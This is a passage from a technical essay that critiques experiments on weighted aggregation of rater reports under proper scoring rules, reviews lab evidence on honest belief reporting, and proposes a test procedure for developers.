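Another remedy is to change the score. Here, a careful rater moves from a belief of 0.5 to about 0.82 or 0.18. This improves the quadratic score by 0.1 and the zero-one score, which depends only on whether the report is on the right side of 0.5, by 0.32. A score that is 90% zero-one and 10% quadratic improves by 0.29, almost three times as much as the quadratic score alone, and is still strictly proper. However, the penalty for reporting 0.9 instead of 0.8 falls to a tenth of its former size, which a developer who mainly worries about lazy raters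 might accept.

### Simulations of the weight updates

Hao and Duan tested their 2024 mechanism on a summarisation task. They took prompts from a dataset of Reddit posts but generated the labelers' preferences and the outcomes at random. One run had five labelers, 100 rounds and 50 prompts per round. More accurate labelers received higher weights, as intended. In another run, with 100 labelers, regret per round fell under their mechanism but not under plain averaging or the median. They reported only weights and regret, so the test doesn't show whether the summaries improved.

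The description also leaves out why some labelers were more accurate than others. If the preferences were uniform random numbers unrelated to the outcomes, each labeler would lose about 0.33 per comparison and the average of 100 labelers would lose about 0.25, so plain averaging would beat the best labeler and have negative regret. The published regret is positive, so the simulated labelers must have had some information about the outcomes.

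The 2026 paper describes its synthetic workers more precisely. Hao and Duan drew random outcomes and moved each worker's belief away from the outcome by a random amount, within these ranges:

| Worker | Distance from the outcome | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.64 |

Worker 1's share was above 0.9 at the end of the 500 rounds. According to the update formula, it would pass 0.9 after about 190 rounds. When the system could ask only one worker per round, his chance of being selected reached nearly 0.8 after 2,500 rounds.

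This is an easy test. Worker 1 is nearly perfect, worker 2 is close to guessing, and the other three are always on the wrong side of 0.5. If those three saw the outcomes, they would soon notice their error and reverse their answers. If the other four workers instead had an expected loss only 0.02 higher than the best worker's, the best worker's share after 500 rounds would be about 30%.

In a comparison with 50 workers, Hao and Duan found that the regret per round of Hedge, the exponential update, did not fall as they added rounds. They attribute this to misreporting. They gave Hedge the same step size as their own rule, about 0.08 for 500 rounds. At that step size, a worker who wants more weight has no reason to exaggerate by more than about 0.008. The step size shrinks as the number of rounds grows, so this distortion shrinks too, and Hedge's regret per round should have approached zero.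 Either the simulated workers lied far more than was in their interest, or something else kept Hedge's regret high.

### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on radio data

In a test with a real language model, Hao and Duan fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to classify a radio channel as busy or idle. The data came from five software-controlled radios and covered about 500,000 transmissions on four channels. The radios' own estimates, which varied in noise and bias, stood in for human reports. The test ran for 20 rounds, each with 20,000 items for training and 5,000 for testing.

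Hao and Duan compared their mechanism with the median, Hedge, expectation-maximisation and two other aggregation methods. Their mechanism had the highest win rate at every round and for every size of GPT-2 they tried, while the median was the best of the alternatives. The mechanism still led with 15 and 25 workers, although it took longer to find the accurate ones.

In this experiment, the win rate is the fraction of test items that the fine-tuned model gets right and the original model gets wrong. It doesn't account for items that the original model gets right and the fine-tuned model gets wrong. This is an unusual use of the term, which normally means how often judges prefer one model's response to another's.

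Suppose the original model is right on 50 of 100 items. One fine-tuned model corrects 40 of the errors but gets 30 items wrong that the original got right, so its win rate is 40% and its accuracy is 60%. Another corrects only 30 errors but makes no new ones, so its win rate is 30% and its accuracy is 80%. The less accurate model therefore has the higher win rate. A model that always gave the opposite answer to the original would have the highest possible win rate, 50%, but its accuracy would also be only 50%. Accuracy on the same test items would have been more informative.

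The comparison also omits a plain average of honest reports, so it doesn't measure how much the changing weights contributed. It is also too short for the weights to change much. With five raters and 20 rounds, α is 0.27. If the best rater's expected loss is 0.05 and the others' is 0.15, the best rater's share of the total weight rises only from 20% to 30%.

Hao and Duan also blame misreporting for the poor results of several rival methods, but they give no formula for how the reports were distorted. If Hedge used the same step size as their mechanism, a strategic rater would exaggerate by at most about 0.03, which seems too small to explain why Hedge did so badly.

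### Real forecasts, with no chance to respond

Freeman and colleagues took their football forecasts from two seasons of a public contest run by FiveThirtyEight, with 267 games in each season. More than 15,000 people took part each season, but only 302 in the first and 375 in the second forecast every game. For each group size, the researchers drew ten random groups from these participants and ran every algorithm 50 times on each group.

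WSU nearly tied with the ordinary multiplicative rule but did worse than Hedge. When the system could see only one forecast per game, WSU-UX did only slightly worse than EXP3, a much better result than WSU-UX's theoretical guarantee suggests.

Every algorithm received the same forecasts, and the forecasters didn't know that anyone would later use their forecasts this way. They were competing for places on a public leaderboard, which can itself encourage bold reports. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people report more honestly under WSU than under Hedge.

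The regular participants were also only about 2% of the forecasters. Raters who never miss a round may be more accurate or more motivated than the rest, and a real labelling project would have to deal with missing reports.

Their simulation with 50 forecasters shows why a developer should always include a plain average in such comparisons. The chance of outcome 1 changed from 40% to 60% halfway through. All the algorithms that averaged reports had negative regret, meaning they beat the best single forecaster, because the forecasters' errors largely cancelled out. A plain average would have lost about 0.25 per round, compared with about 0.31 for a typical member of the two best groups. According to the paper, the third group, whose beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, does best over all rounds, but with quadratic loss its members lose about 0.33. Low regret against the best rater therefore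 doesn't prove that changing the weights was worthwhile.

| Experiment | Where the reports came from | Response to incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and Duan, 2024 | Random numbers | Assumed |
| Hao and Duan, 2026, synthetic | Random outcomes plus noise | Assumed |
| Hao and Duan, 2026, GPT-2 | Radio measurements | Assumed |
| Freeman and colleagues | Human forecasts from a contest | Not tested; same reports for every algorithm |

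### Do people answer honestly under proper scoring rules?

Economists have studied this question in the laboratory. Much of the recent work concerns the binarized scoring rule, a version of the lottery for a fixed prize that makes honest reporting the best strategy for people who dislike risk. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, a person wins the prize if their loss is smaller than a random number. In early experiments, the rule worked better than paying people their quadratic score.

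Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a mechanism for eliciting beliefs with students at the University of Pittsburgh. A computer chose a red or a blue urn, and the students, who knew the probability of each, reported the chance that the urn was red. The researchers had supplied the probabilities, so they knew what an honest report would be. A student who reported r won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the urn was red and 1 − r² if it was blue.

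A student who knows that the chance of red is 0.8 wins 84% of the time if he reports 0.8 and 83% of the time if he reports 0.7, so the misreport lowers his average winnings by $0.08. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 raises his chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue and lowers it from 96% to 91% if the urn is red. Someone who compares these changes without weighting them by how likely each urn is may find the lower report attractive.

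Danz and colleagues varied what students knew about the incentives, with three sessions of about 20 students planned for each version:

- With full numerical information, many students misreported, usually by moving towards 0.5. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, an earlier version of the study, put the error rate above 40% and found that only 15% of participants were consistently truthful.
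- With a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, there were fewer false reports and no general pull towards the centre, but errors remained common.
- Without numerical information about the incentives, students made far fewer false reports and showed no systematic bias.
- When students learned about the incentives gradually, from feedback after each round, they started out about as honest as those without the information. Their false reports then rose to the level of the fully informed group.

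In another test, the researchers dropped the question about beliefs and asked students to choose between the pairs of winning chances. Most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance, so confusion about how to report a probability cannot be the only cause of misreporting.

Danz and colleagues propose two minimum conditions for what they call behavioral incentive compatibility, and the binarized scoring rule failed both. The first is that telling people about the incentives should make them more truthful. The second is that most people who choose directly among the rewards should pick the one that is best according to the theory.

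The bias can also change a study's conclusions. The researchers repeated an earlier experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants had no numerical information about the incentives, men were more overconfident, and this helped explain why they entered more often, as in the original study. When participants had the information, the gap in reported confidence disappeared.

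Later work supports the finding. In a *Replication Report*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed the bias towards the centre, but only by reanalysing the original data. In a wider review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson concluded that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage honest answers. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which payment schemes designed to reward truthful answers did not always produce better data than simply asking people.

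Incentives can still help. Danz and colleagues also cite several older studies in which paying people improved their reports, and payment rules that reward honest reporting did better than rules that don't. The problem seems to be how people understand the numbers.

Showing raters their weights after every round could make them less honest, as this kind of feedback did with the students. Hao and Duan's rule with α = 0.12 also gives raters a weaker incentive to be honest than the students had. In the urn experiment, a misreport of 0.1 lowered a student's chance of winning by about 1.2%, from 84% to 83%. Under the rule, the same misreport lowers a rater's next weight by about 0.12%.

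However, no one in these experiments competed for influence or carried a weight from one round to the next. Raters who work on a project for months may learn that honest reporting is in their interest or how to exploit the rule, and finding out which requires testing the actual mechanism.

### A test procedure

A developer can find many weaknesses with a short program before involving any raters. For each belief in a range, the program tries every report from 0 to 1 and finds the one that serves the rater best. The results depend heavily on what the rater wants, so the developer should repeat the search for each plausible objective.

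The table shows an example for Hao and Duan's rule with five equally weighted raters and α = 0.12. One rater believes 0.7, and the other four report 0.3.

| What the rater wants or can do | Best report |
|---|---|
| The highest expected next weight | 0.700 |
| The highest expected next share | 0.702 |
| The highest expected square root of his next weight (risk-averse) | 0.695 |
| The highest weight after two rounds, if outcome 1 would make him certain next time and outcome 0 would leave him at 0.5 | 0.706 |
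| More weight, worth 10 to him, and a higher label, worth 1 per unit | 0.783 |
| More money for himself and a partner with equal weight who believes 0.3 | 0.500 |
| More weight, and he can re-register at a weight of 1 | Any report |

With this step size, competition for shares hardly matters. Much bigger problems arise when raters have a stake in the label, collude with a partner or can easily re-register, and the standard proofs don't cover any of these cases. The developer should fix these problems before trying to remove the last few thousandths of difference between a rater's best report and an honest one.

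The full procedure has five steps:

1. Search for the best report under each objective, using many combinations of beliefs, weights and reports by the others. Include cases where the others' reports, or the rater's later beliefs, depend on the outcome. Repeat the search for early, middle and late rounds.
2. Let one simulated rater run several accounts, and let two raters coordinate. Add a cost of effort and check whether careful work pays.
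3. Simulate the whole process with the best reports from these searches. Compare the system's loss with that of a plain average of the same raters' honest beliefs. If the plain average does as well, there is no reason to accept the risks of changing the weights.
4. Test the rule on people, using questions with known probabilities. For example, tell raters that users chose the first response in 70 of 100 past cases, and ask how likely the next user is to do the same. Assign people at random to a fixed payment, the rule with a simple explanation, the rule with full numerical information, or the rule with their weight shown after every round. Ask some of them to choose directly among the possible rewards as well.
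5. Pay a separate group to beat the rule. Let them talk to each other and open extra accounts, and reward them for gaining weight or moving the label.

The human test has to be fairly large to detect small distortions. If the raters' average errors have a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting a shift of 0.05 with 80% probability takes about 140 people per group, and detecting a shift of 0.03 takes about 400. The developer should decide in advance how large a shift to tolerate, and run the test for enough rounds that raters have time to learn how the rule works.
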